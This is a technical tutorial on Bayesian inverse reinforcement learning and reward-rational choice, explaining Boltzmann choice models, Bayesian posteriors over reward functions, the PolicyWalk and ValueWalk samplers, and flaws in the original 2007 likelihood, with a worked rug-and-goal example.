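# Inferring reward from human behaviour: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and reward-rational choice

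## Reward functions, noisy choices and Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or course of behaviour, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

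The main practical reason to infer rewards from behaviour is that good reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 to any action that brings the car's speed closer to the speed of traffic and -1 to any action that moves it further away. This leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and tune them against each other. Recordings of people merging already reflect the balance the designer wants.

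In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed the method of that name, which infers a probability distribution over reward functions from recorded actions. Reward-rational choice, a framework from 2020, applies the same inference to other things people do, such as comparing two samples of a machine's behaviour, pushing its arm or giving it an instruction. This wider scope is useful because demonstrating a task is often a clumsy way to convey what one wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that asking a machine for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than showing it by making the coffee oneself at eight for several days.

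### Markov decision processes

Most of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1:

M = (States, Actions, T, γ)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many textbooks include the reward function r in the MDP. Ramachandran and Amir define the MDP without r and call the two together a Markov decision *problem*, which suits a setting where r is unknown. Authors also differ on whether r scores a state, a state-action pair, or a transition from one state to the next. Ramachandran and Amir score states alone because, they argue, behaviour usually carries little information about the worth of individual actions.

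A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …)

A policy is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action:

π(a | s) = probability of taking action a in state s

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The discounted total along a trajectory is

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

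With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the discounted total. The value of a policy at a state, V(s), is the expected discounted total from that state onward. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value at any state.

The optimal Q-value does most of the work in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally ever after:

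Q*(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V*(s′) is the value of acting optimally from s′, which equals the largest Q*(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available there. Turning towards a door earns no reward by itself, but its Q-value is high if something good lies behind the door, so a single small action can be evidence about a distant goal. Finding Q* for a given reward function requires solving the decision problem for that reward.

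### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave algorithms for the case where the environment is an MDP.

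Copying a policy without inferring the reward can fail when the surroundings change. A copied route is useless once the road closes, but someone who knows that the driver wanted to get to the airport quickly can plan a new one. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change in how noisy the environment is can spoil a copied policy while leaving the reward function usable. They cite a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an inferred reward. Researchers used an expert pilot's recorded flights to infer how the pilot weighed 24 features of the flight, then trained the helicopter on the resulting reward function. Producing a policy that does well by the demonstrator's own standard is called apprenticeship learning. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish it from reward learning, where the reward function itself is of interest, as it might be to a psychologist.

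Both tasks face the same problem, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy. For any observed policy, there is a large set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. The set always includes the all-zero reward, because if every state is worth 0, every policy has value 0 and none beats the observed one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent with no preferences might happen to behave exactly like one with strong preferences, so an algorithm that was certain to recognise the indifferent agent would wrongly infer zero reward for the other agent too.

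Rescaling adds more reward functions to the set. Multiplying every reward by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes the value of every policy from V to aV + b/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since it only means that reward has no natural unit or zero point.

The serious problem is that rewards that differ in substance can explain the same behaviour. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, an expert keeps returning to a state s₁, where its chosen action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s₁ itself, or it may return only for the chance of reaching s₂, or only for the chance of reaching s₃. All three explanations fit the behaviour, but they would predict different behaviour if there were a direct path to s₂. Watching the expert for longer may not help. Cao,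 Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by adding heuristics that pick the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This yields a single answer, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. But the heuristic, rather than the behaviour, determines which of the fitting rewards is chosen. Ramachandran and Amir instead keep all the candidates and assign a probability to each.

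### Boltzmann choice

Assigning probabilities to reward functions requires a human model, which is an assumption about how likely each behaviour would be if a given reward function were the true one. Perfect optimisation is a bad assumption because it gives every mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake by the demonstrator would permanently rule out the true reward function.

The usual replacement is Boltzmann choice. Suppose a person with reward function r chooses an option c from a choice set C, and write v(c) for the value of c under r. Then

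P(c | r) = exp(β v(c)) / Σ exp(β v(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. When the options are actions in an MDP, v(c) is the optimal Q-value. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. If there are two options and one is better by 1 unit, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

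The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature has a given energy. Notation varies. Ramachandran and Amir write α for β, and *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, uses λ = 1/β, so a large λ means a careless person.

The formula is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a constraint on choice probabilities known as the Choice Axiom, from which the formula can be derived. If a menu offers coffee, tea and milk, the axiom requires the probability of choosing coffee to equal the probability of choosing either hot drink, multiplied by the probability of choosing coffee when only the hot drinks are available. Luce proved that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a positive number attached to it and people choose each option with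 probability proportional to its number. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) sets out this result. Writing each number as the exponential of a value gives the Boltzmann formula.

Yellott studied a second way to derive Luce's choice rule. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone had modelled a person whose impression of each option is its true value plus random noise, and who picks whichever option seems best at that moment. If the noise follows a bell curve, the model's predictions for pairs of options are almost identical to Luce's. If the noise follows a double exponential distribution, the predictions match Luce's exactly for choice sets of any size. Yellott proved that no other distribution achieves this once people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. So one can interpret a Boltzmann chooser as someone who wants the best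 option but misjudges values a little. Such a person often confuses options that are close in value but rarely picks one that is much worse than the best.

None of this shows that people actually choose this way. Ramachandran and Amir adopted the form because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to reason with. Luce's axiom is also hard to test fully, because his characterisation requires data on every possible menu, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that most experiments and surveys cannot collect that much. The rule also implies that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, which looks plainly wrong. Suppose someone likes coffee and tea equally and picks each half the time. If they are also offered a second, identical cup of coffee, the rule predicts that they will pick coffee two thirds of the time. Hardly anyone would choose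 that way. This matters for reward inference because the modeller often has to guess which options the person had in mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that Boltzmann choice describes a failure to optimise and does not model a person who is still exploring or finding out what they like.

Modelling choices as noisy makes the all-zero reward a less plausible explanation of consistent behaviour. If every option is worth 0, the Boltzmann formula makes them all equally likely, so the probability of a person picking a particular one of three options ten times in a row is about 1 in 59,000. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly criticises the standard example for suggesting that ambiguity is always total, since a constant reward cannot explain everything in some models of noisy behaviour. But plenty of ambiguity remains. Adding a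 constant to every option's value leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor. Doubling all the values and halving β also changes nothing, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) confirms that many rewards fit any given policy, whether one models the expert as an exact or a noisy optimiser.

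### Bayes' rule over rewards

Bayes' rule combines the human model with whatever the machine assumed beforehand:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) P(r′)

Here P(r) is the prior, the probability of reward function r before the person has done anything. P(c | r) comes from the human model. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate rewards r′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The posterior, P(r | c), is the probability of r given the choice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem in these terms, nearly two decades after Ramachandran and Amir. If the person makes several choices, and each depends only on r and the situation at the time, their probabilities multiply.

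Comparing two candidates makes the effect easier to see, because the denominator drops out:

P(r₁ | c) / P(r₂ | c) = [P(c | r₁) / P(c | r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)]

A choice that is three times as likely under r₁ as under r₂ triples the odds in favour of r₁. But Bayes' rule does not remove degeneracy, because choices that are equally likely under both rewards leave the odds at their prior value, however many are observed.

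### A room with a rug

A small example will carry these ideas through different kinds of evidence. A person stands in a room with a goal on the far side and a rug in between. The person can go straight across the rug to the goal (S), go the long way round to the goal (L), or not move (N). A machine that watches the person considers three reward functions, each of which gives a value to each whole course of behaviour:

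| Candidate reward | S | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | -1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rug does not matter | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | -4 | -1 | 0 |

Reaching the goal adds 3 to the reward, unless the goal is worthless. Crossing the rug subtracts 4, unless the rug does not matter. The detour always subtracts 1. Many reward functions in this literature are also weighted sums of features, where the features are known and the machine has to infer the weights.

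The best option is different under each candidate: L if the person wants to protect the rug and reach the goal, S if the rug does not matter, and N if the goal is worthless. The prior is uniform, so each candidate starts with a probability of one third, and β is 1. Since the values already cover whole trajectories, they go straight into the Boltzmann formula, without any discounting. Under "protect the rug", the probability that the person takes the long way round is

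P(L | protect the rug) = e² / (e⁻¹ + e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / (0.37 + 7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.84

So about one time in six, a person who wants to reach the goal without damaging the rug will not walk round it.

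## An expert in a small decision process: Bayesian IRL as first proposed

Suppose the person in the room takes the long way round (L). The Boltzmann formula gave this a probability of 0.84 under "protect the rug". It gives 0.26 under "rug does not matter" and 0.27 under "protect the rug, goal worthless". Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

| Candidate reward | Prior | P(L \| r) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
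| Protect the rug | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

A second detour would raise the probability of "protect the rug" to 0.84. The other two candidates stay almost equally probable because L is one unit worse than the best option under each of them.

Ramachandran and Amir apply the same kind of update to an expert in an MDP. Each of the expert's choices is now a single action, and the candidate reward functions are all the ways of assigning a number to each state. With 16 states, a candidate is a list of 16 numbers, and the prior and posterior are distributions over such lists.

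### Two assumptions about the expert

The data are state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (sₖ, aₖ) produced by an expert. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, and so is not, for example, taking random actions to explore. They also assume that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time or in response to what has happened so far. An expert who has finished learning the task can satisfy both assumptions, but one who is still learning violates the second.

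Stationarity lets the machine multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. The first assumption suggests that actions with higher Q-values should be more likely, which Ramachandran and Amir express as

P((s, a) | r) = (1/Z) exp(β Q*(s, a))

where Z is a normalising term. Multiplying over all the observations and applying Bayes' rule gives the posterior, up to a constant:

P(r | data) ∝ exp(β [Q*(s₁, a₁) + … + Q*(sₖ, aₖ)]) P(r)

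Bayesian IRL does not require the expert's whole policy. Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the demonstrations can be incomplete, or even just unconnected state-action pairs. They can also contain mistakes.

### Priors

If nothing more is known about the task, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. They suggest four such distributions for the reward x of a single state:

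| Prior | Density proportional to | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, for x between -Rmax and Rmax | No knowledge beyond the range |
| Gaussian | exp(-x² / 2σ²) | Most states have rewards near zero |
| Laplacian | exp(-\|x\| / 2σ) | Most states have rewards near zero, with more room for large exceptions |
| Beta | 1 / √[(x/Rmax)(1 - x/Rmax)] | Planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones |

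Rmax is the largest reward allowed and σ sets the spread. The paper's Beta density applies to rewards between 0 and Rmax and is highest at the two ends.

Independence is a poor assumption when similar states have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Each state is a list of facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. Once the agent has picked up the treasure, the state of the door makes no difference, so two states that differ only in the door should have about the same reward. They capture this with an Ising prior, which they borrow from the physics of magnets:

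P(r) ∝ exp(-J Σ r(s) r(s′) - H Σ r(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. A negative J makes neighbours likely to have rewards of the same sign, and H shifts all the rewards up or down.

### From a posterior to a policy

A machine needs more than a posterior over reward functions to decide what to do. If the aim is to estimate the reward, the posterior mean minimises expected squared error and the posterior median minimises expected absolute error. In apprenticeship learning, the aim is to find a policy that loses little value under the expert's true reward. The loss at a state s is V*(s) - V(s), where V* is the value of the optimal policy and V is the value of the machine's policy, both computed for that reward.

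Ramachandran and Amir prove that the machine can minimise the expected value of this loss by averaging the reward functions over the posterior and following the optimal policy for that average reward.

The proof is short. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards:

V(s) = Σ w(s, s′) r(s′)

The weight w(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts at s and follows the policy. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Taking the average over the posterior therefore gives

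E[V(s)] = Σ w(s, s′) E[r(s′)]

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value at every state. The other part of the shortfall, V*, doesn't depend on which policy the machine picks, so this policy also has the lowest expected shortfall at every state.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for shortfalls combined across states by any "p-norm", a family of ways to turn a list of numbers into one. Their argument works for p = 1, which simply adds up the shortfalls, but it does not extend to the others. Suppose that two rewards, A and B, are equally probable, and that a policy must go left or right in each of two states:

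| Choice | Shortfall under A | Shortfall under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| State 1, right | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| State 2, left | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| State 2, right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward goes left in state 1 and right in state 2. Its total expected shortfall is 1, compared with 1.1 for going left in both. But if the loss is the largest shortfall in any state (the case p = ∞), the mean-reward policy always loses 1, while going left in both states loses nothing under A and 1.2 under B, an average of 0.6. This matters little in practice, because the sum is a natural measure and is the one Ramachandran and Amir use in their experiments.

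Later work relies on the same linearity. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it to show that the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimises Bayesian regret, another name for the expected shortfall. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. They minimise squared error, which pushes the network's output towards the mean reward given the behaviour. They prove that with enough data this approach is optimal on average for choosing policies as well as for estimating rewards.

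### The mean or the most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the posterior mean as the reward estimate. The mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour is suboptimal, so the optimal policy for the mean can contradict the demonstrations. They recommend using the most probable reward function instead, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

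Their example is a row of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always jumps back to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to try to move right from every state. The machine is given the optimal action in every state and the three middle rewards, and has to estimate the two at the ends. The optimal policy for the most probable reward matches the expert's in every state. The optimal policy for the mean reward jumps back from the leftmost state and, with a uniform prior, from the second state too.

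The priors explain much of this. Choi and Kim centre a bell curve on each true reward, but with a standard deviation of 1, and they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. The resulting distributions are almost flat, with means of about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. The two means are therefore nearly equal before any demonstration, and a few demonstrations do not seem to move them far enough.

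The disagreement is about what counts as a loss. In the room example, suppose the person does not move (N) and the machine assumes a fairly careless person, with β = 0.3. The posterior is 0.29 for "protect the rug", 0.20 for "rug does not matter" and 0.51 for "goal worthless". Staying put, as the person did, is best under the most probable reward, but the detour is best under the mean reward. The detour wastes only 1 unit if the goal is worthless, whereas staying put loses 2 units if the person wants both the goal and an undamaged rug, and 3 if the rug does not matter. The expected loss is 0.71 for the detour and 1.18 for staying put.

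The most probable reward is better if an estimate is useful only when it is exactly right, or if the machine should reproduce the behaviour it saw, while the mean is better if small errors do less harm than large ones. Contradicting the demonstrations is not in itself a fault when the demonstrator makes mistakes, but the demonstrator in Choi and Kim's five-state example made none.

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in gridworlds, which are simulated grids where an agent moves one cell at a time. The grids had 24 × 24 or 32 × 32 cells, divided into regions each with its own reward, and the machine was given ten trajectories of 50 steps. They report that the most probable reward was consistently better, both in its distance from the true reward and in the value of the resulting policy. Their figures support this when the prior was the Gaussian that generated the rewards. On the smallest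 problem, the policy for the mean lost 2.21 in value and the policy for the most probable reward lost 0.16, though the gaps on the other problems were much smaller. With a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true reward in all four problems where they tested both, but the most probable reward still gave the better policy in three of them.

The Gaussian results seem to conflict with the theorem. If the true rewards come from the prior and the expert behaves as the human model assumes, no estimate can achieve a higher value on average than the exact posterior mean. Three features of the experiment could each explain the gap: the expert followed an optimal policy instead of a noisy one, the sampler only approximates the mean, and each result averages just ten data sets.

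In a simulated car race, the difference was easier to interpret. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1. Both methods overestimated the value of speed: the mean put it at 0.32 and the most probable reward at 0.29. The car trained on the mean spent longer on the track at high speed and took 33 steps to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the car trained on the most probable reward and 20 for the expert.

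Ramachandran and Amir had anticipated part of this debate. They argue that the posterior usually has several peaks, so the highest one may represent it poorly. They also state that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, if the expert is optimal and the machine knows the whole policy. They omit the proof, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their printed likelihood, because Ng and Russell score the gap in value between the expert's action and the alternatives, while exp(β Q*) depends only on the value of the expert's action. Choi and Kim extend the idea to several earlier algorithms, showing that each returns a most probable reward under a suitable choice of likelihood and prior.

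### PolicyWalk

Computing the posterior mean exactly would require an integral with one dimension per state. Ramachandran and Amir instead estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the space of reward functions, spending more time where the posterior is higher. The average of the reward functions it visits approximates the posterior mean.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between the points of a grid with spacing δ, where each point is a complete reward function. It works as follows:

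1. Pick a random grid point r and compute an optimal policy π for it.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring grid points, r′, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under r′ for every state and action.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π would take, π is no longer optimal. In that case, compute a new optimal policy, starting the search from π.
5. Move to r′ with probability min{1, P(r′ | data) / P(r | data)}, and otherwise stay at r.
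6. Return to step 2.

Step 5 always accepts a move to a more probable reward function. If the proposed function is half as probable as the current one, it accepts the move half of the time. Because this step uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, the algorithm never has to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Steps 3 and 4 save the time a straightforward sampler would spend solving a whole decision problem for every proposed reward. The expected visits to each state depend only on the policy, so as long as π stays optimal, its Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards and are quick to update. When a small step changes the optimal policy, the new policy is usually close to the old one, and a few rounds of improvement are enough to find it.

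The method's main weakness is still the amount of computation that planning requires. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it may have to plan thousands of times, and they are among several groups to have proposed faster algorithms. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the method's performance depended most on the initial reward function, which the sampler improved only slightly. They started from Ng and Russell's solution, on Ramachandran's advice, because random starting points generally gave worse results. PolicyWalk is still used on small problems, for example in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

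### The missing denominator

The likelihood in the 2007 paper is flawed because Ramachandran and Amir treat Z as a constant and absorb it into the overall constant of the posterior. The probabilities of the available actions must add up to 1 under each reward function, so the full Boltzmann formula divides exp(β Q*(s, a)) by the sum of exp(β Q*(s, a′)) over all available actions a′. This sum depends on the reward function r, so it does not cancel when the sampler compares two rewards.

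Leaving out the denominator changes the answer in the room example. The evidence from L becomes e² under "protect the rug", e² under "rug does not matter" and e⁻¹ under "goal worthless", which gives a posterior of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead of the correct 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The first two candidates are tied because each gives the detour a value of 2, and they would stay tied however many times the person walked round the rug. Only the denominator separates them, because it includes the value of S, which is the better option for a person who does not care about the rug.

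Omitting the denominator favours reward functions with high values. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the likelihood in the full formula, but it increases the likelihood without limit if the denominator is missing. With a uniform prior, the resulting posterior peaks at the reward function that gives Rmax to every state, under which all behaviour is equally good.

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an example of a robot learning whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. The "vertical" reward function gives its worst angle about -1.6, which is still higher than the -5 that the "horizontal" one gives its best angle. A robot that ignores the denominator therefore finds every demonstration more likely under "vertical". The more reliable it assumes the person to be, the more certain it becomes that "vertical" is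 correct, even if the person holds the cup perfectly horizontally.

They show that ignoring the denominator is safe only if it has the same value for every candidate reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length 1, the feature totals of all possible trajectories must form a sphere centred on zero. Real tasks will hardly ever meet this condition. They also simulated 100 people in each of three tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Robots that ignored the denominator made the largest errors in all three.

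Most later authors, including Choi and Kim, Brown and Niekum, and Bajgar and colleagues, write the full formula and credit it to the 2007 paper. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead take the original formula literally and call its exponential term an "ad hoc choice" that is "probably the weakest point in this approach". Using the full formula takes little extra computation in a small MDP, since PolicyWalk already computes the Q-value of every action in step 3. It is much harder when the options are continuous motions of a robot arm, because the sum over options becomes an integral.

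### Reward scale and the promise of fast sampling

A sampler is only useful if it covers the posterior in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk does so in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states, N. Their proof requires the largest reward, Rmax, to shrink in proportion to 1/N.

The condition comes from an earlier result on random walks over grids. That result bounds the number of steps by an expression that includes the factor e^(2G), where G measures how far the logarithm of the posterior is from being concave, or dome-shaped. Domes are easy to explore because they have no separate peaks. Unfortunately Q* has the opposite shape, since it is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, one for each policy. Ramachandran and Amir get round this by making the whole surface nearly flat. If the rewards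 are small, the log posterior cannot vary much, whatever its shape, and

G ≤ 2 β N Rmax / (1 - γ)

Here they use N for both the number of observations and the number of states. If Rmax is proportional to 1/N, the factors of N cancel and G stays bounded. If Rmax is fixed, G can grow with N and the guaranteed number of steps grows exponentially. Restoring the missing denominator doubles this bound on G but doesn't otherwise change the argument.

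Requiring small rewards changes the inference. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the machine treats the expert as much more careless. Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. They are right about the optimal policy, but this rescaling happens after the inference and doesn't remove the effect on it.

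In the room example, dividing all the values by ten while keeping β at 1 changes the posterior after one detour to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Multiplying the values by ten after the update restores the original rewards, but not the original probability of 0.62 for "protect the rug". To recover that probability, the machine would have to set β to 10 before the update, which would also return the bound on G to its original size.

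Even with rescaling, therefore, the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when the demonstrations, taken together, can change the prior density by at most a fixed factor that does not grow with the size of the problem. The guarantee is weak even then. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, the bound on G is 20, and the factor e^(2G) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. PolicyWalk may still be fast in practice, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that it will be.

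Demonstrations cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards, so the modeller has to fix one of them by convention or by a prior. Ramachandran and Amir choose β by hand and limit the rewards through the prior. Brown and Niekum want an upper bound on the value a policy might lose, which would be meaningless if the rewards could be rescaled at will. They therefore describe rewards as weighted sums of features, require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, and modify PolicyWalk to sample only such weights. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis confine the rewards to a fixed range and give β a prior, so that the sampler estimates β along with the rewards. Their estimate of β is meaningful only relative to that range.

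### The experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1000 states. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but gave PolicyWalk a uniform prior, so the prior was slightly wrong. They took demonstrations from two kinds of simulated expert. One learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but they kept it from quite reaching the optimal policy. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task required. The experts' mistakes came from incomplete learning and short-sightedness rather than the Boltzmann formula, so this is a mild test of how well the method works when its model of the human is wrong.

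Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's algorithm, measuring how far the inferred reward was from the true one and how much value the resulting policy lost. They report a substantial improvement on both measures, but they present it in graphs and do not state how many runs each point averages. Because Ng and Russell's method neither keeps a whole distribution over rewards nor allows for the expert's mistakes, the experiment cannot show how much each feature contributes to the improvement.

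A second test checked whether the posterior itself was accurate. For an MDP with 16 states, they collected randomly generated rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them beside samples from PolicyWalk for two of the states. The two sets of points looked very similar. This is encouraging, but they compared the points by eye and in only two of the 16 dimensions.

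The third test used the dungeon games. Ramachandran and Amir filled the dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior led to rewards closer to the true ones, as expected if neighbouring states in these games have similar rewards.

An independent comparison was less favourable to the 2007 method. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran several methods on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging over 100 environments, with demonstrators that chose by the full Boltzmann formula. Their own Bayesian sampler found better policies than the demonstrator's, judged by the demonstrator's true reward. Their version of the 2007 method, which left out the formula's denominator, did not improve on the demonstrator on average and was often significantly worse. They blame its restrictive prior. The missing denominator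 may also have contributed, but their sampler changed both the prior and the denominator, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

All of these demonstrators were computer programs. The results show that the method can recover rewards from agents that act nearly optimally. Ramachandran and Amir used no human data, so they could not test whether people's choices fit the likelihood. Brown and Niekum cite later studies in which the Boltzmann formula predicted human actions well.

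## From gridworlds to Atari screens: computing the posterior at larger scale

PolicyWalk is slow because it has to plan repeatedly, and its running time rises steeply with the size of the problem. Bajgar and colleagues measured how long it took to produce one effective sample, a unit that corrects for the strong resemblance between neighbouring points on a random walk. PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds on a grid with 9 states and 246 seconds on a grid with 144, so a thousand effective samples on the larger grid would take almost three days.

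Spreading the work over more processors saves time but doesn't reduce the planning needed for each reward function. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, ran 100 rounds of planning for every reward function they evaluated, on a 10 × 10 grid where the demonstrations came from two experts with different rewards. Eight processes ran 4.79 times as fast as one, but their estimates of each expert's reward differed slightly, and the step that merged their results often counted one expert as several. The score for sorting the demonstrations by expert, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.80 to 0.14. A better merging step could fix this.

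*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning by replacing the Boltzmann formula with an estimate from examples. It assumes that the machine has already seen demonstrations of other tasks with known reward functions. An action is probable under a candidate reward if experts with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states. This technique, called kernel density estimation, works poorly when the reward has many parameters. With one parameter for each cell of a 5 × 5 grid, the inferred reward still led to the correct corner but was wrong in several other cells. For a simulated sepsis ward, Mandyam and colleagues therefore compressed each patient's 46 measurements and the treatment into three features.

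### From Q-values back to rewards

A more widely applicable solution is to reverse the calculation. Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from Q-values takes one line of arithmetic. Rearranging the definition of Q* gives

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) - γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states s′. The reward here belongs to a state and an action together. Suppose that stepping onto the rug has a Q-value of 2, and that the best action from there has a Q-value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the reward for stepping onto the rug must be 2 - 0.9 × 5 = -2.5.

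If the machine knows the transition probabilities, every reward function of this kind has exactly one table of optimal Q-values, and every table of Q-values comes from exactly one reward function. A posterior over one therefore determines a posterior over the other. Bajgar and colleagues built a sampler on this fact and called it ValueWalk. Each step works as follows:

1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
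2. Compute the rewards that these Q-values imply.
3. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations from the Q-values, and the prior probability from the rewards.
4. Accept or reject the Q-values and rewards together.

Step 3 also needs a correction factor, because equal-sized regions of Q-values can correspond to different-sized regions of rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's work, the sampler moves through state values instead of Q-values, so that it has as many unknowns as there are rewards.

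The reversal has a second advantage. Without a planning problem in the middle, it is easy to compute how the posterior changes as each Q-value changes. A sampler can use these gradients to make long jumps to points that are still probable, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Bajgar and colleagues also added it to PolicyWalk, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of speed:

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
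|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

On the largest grid, gradients made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working from Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from the faster and slower methods in any of the nine states.

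That grid also shows why a full posterior is useful. The expert always walked to a corner that ended the episode. The obvious explanation is that the corner had a high reward. The posterior also gave some probability to a mildly negative reward there, but only if the other rewards were negative too, since the expert might then have been ending the episode to escape them. A single best estimate would hide this second explanation, and so would separate uncertainties for each state.

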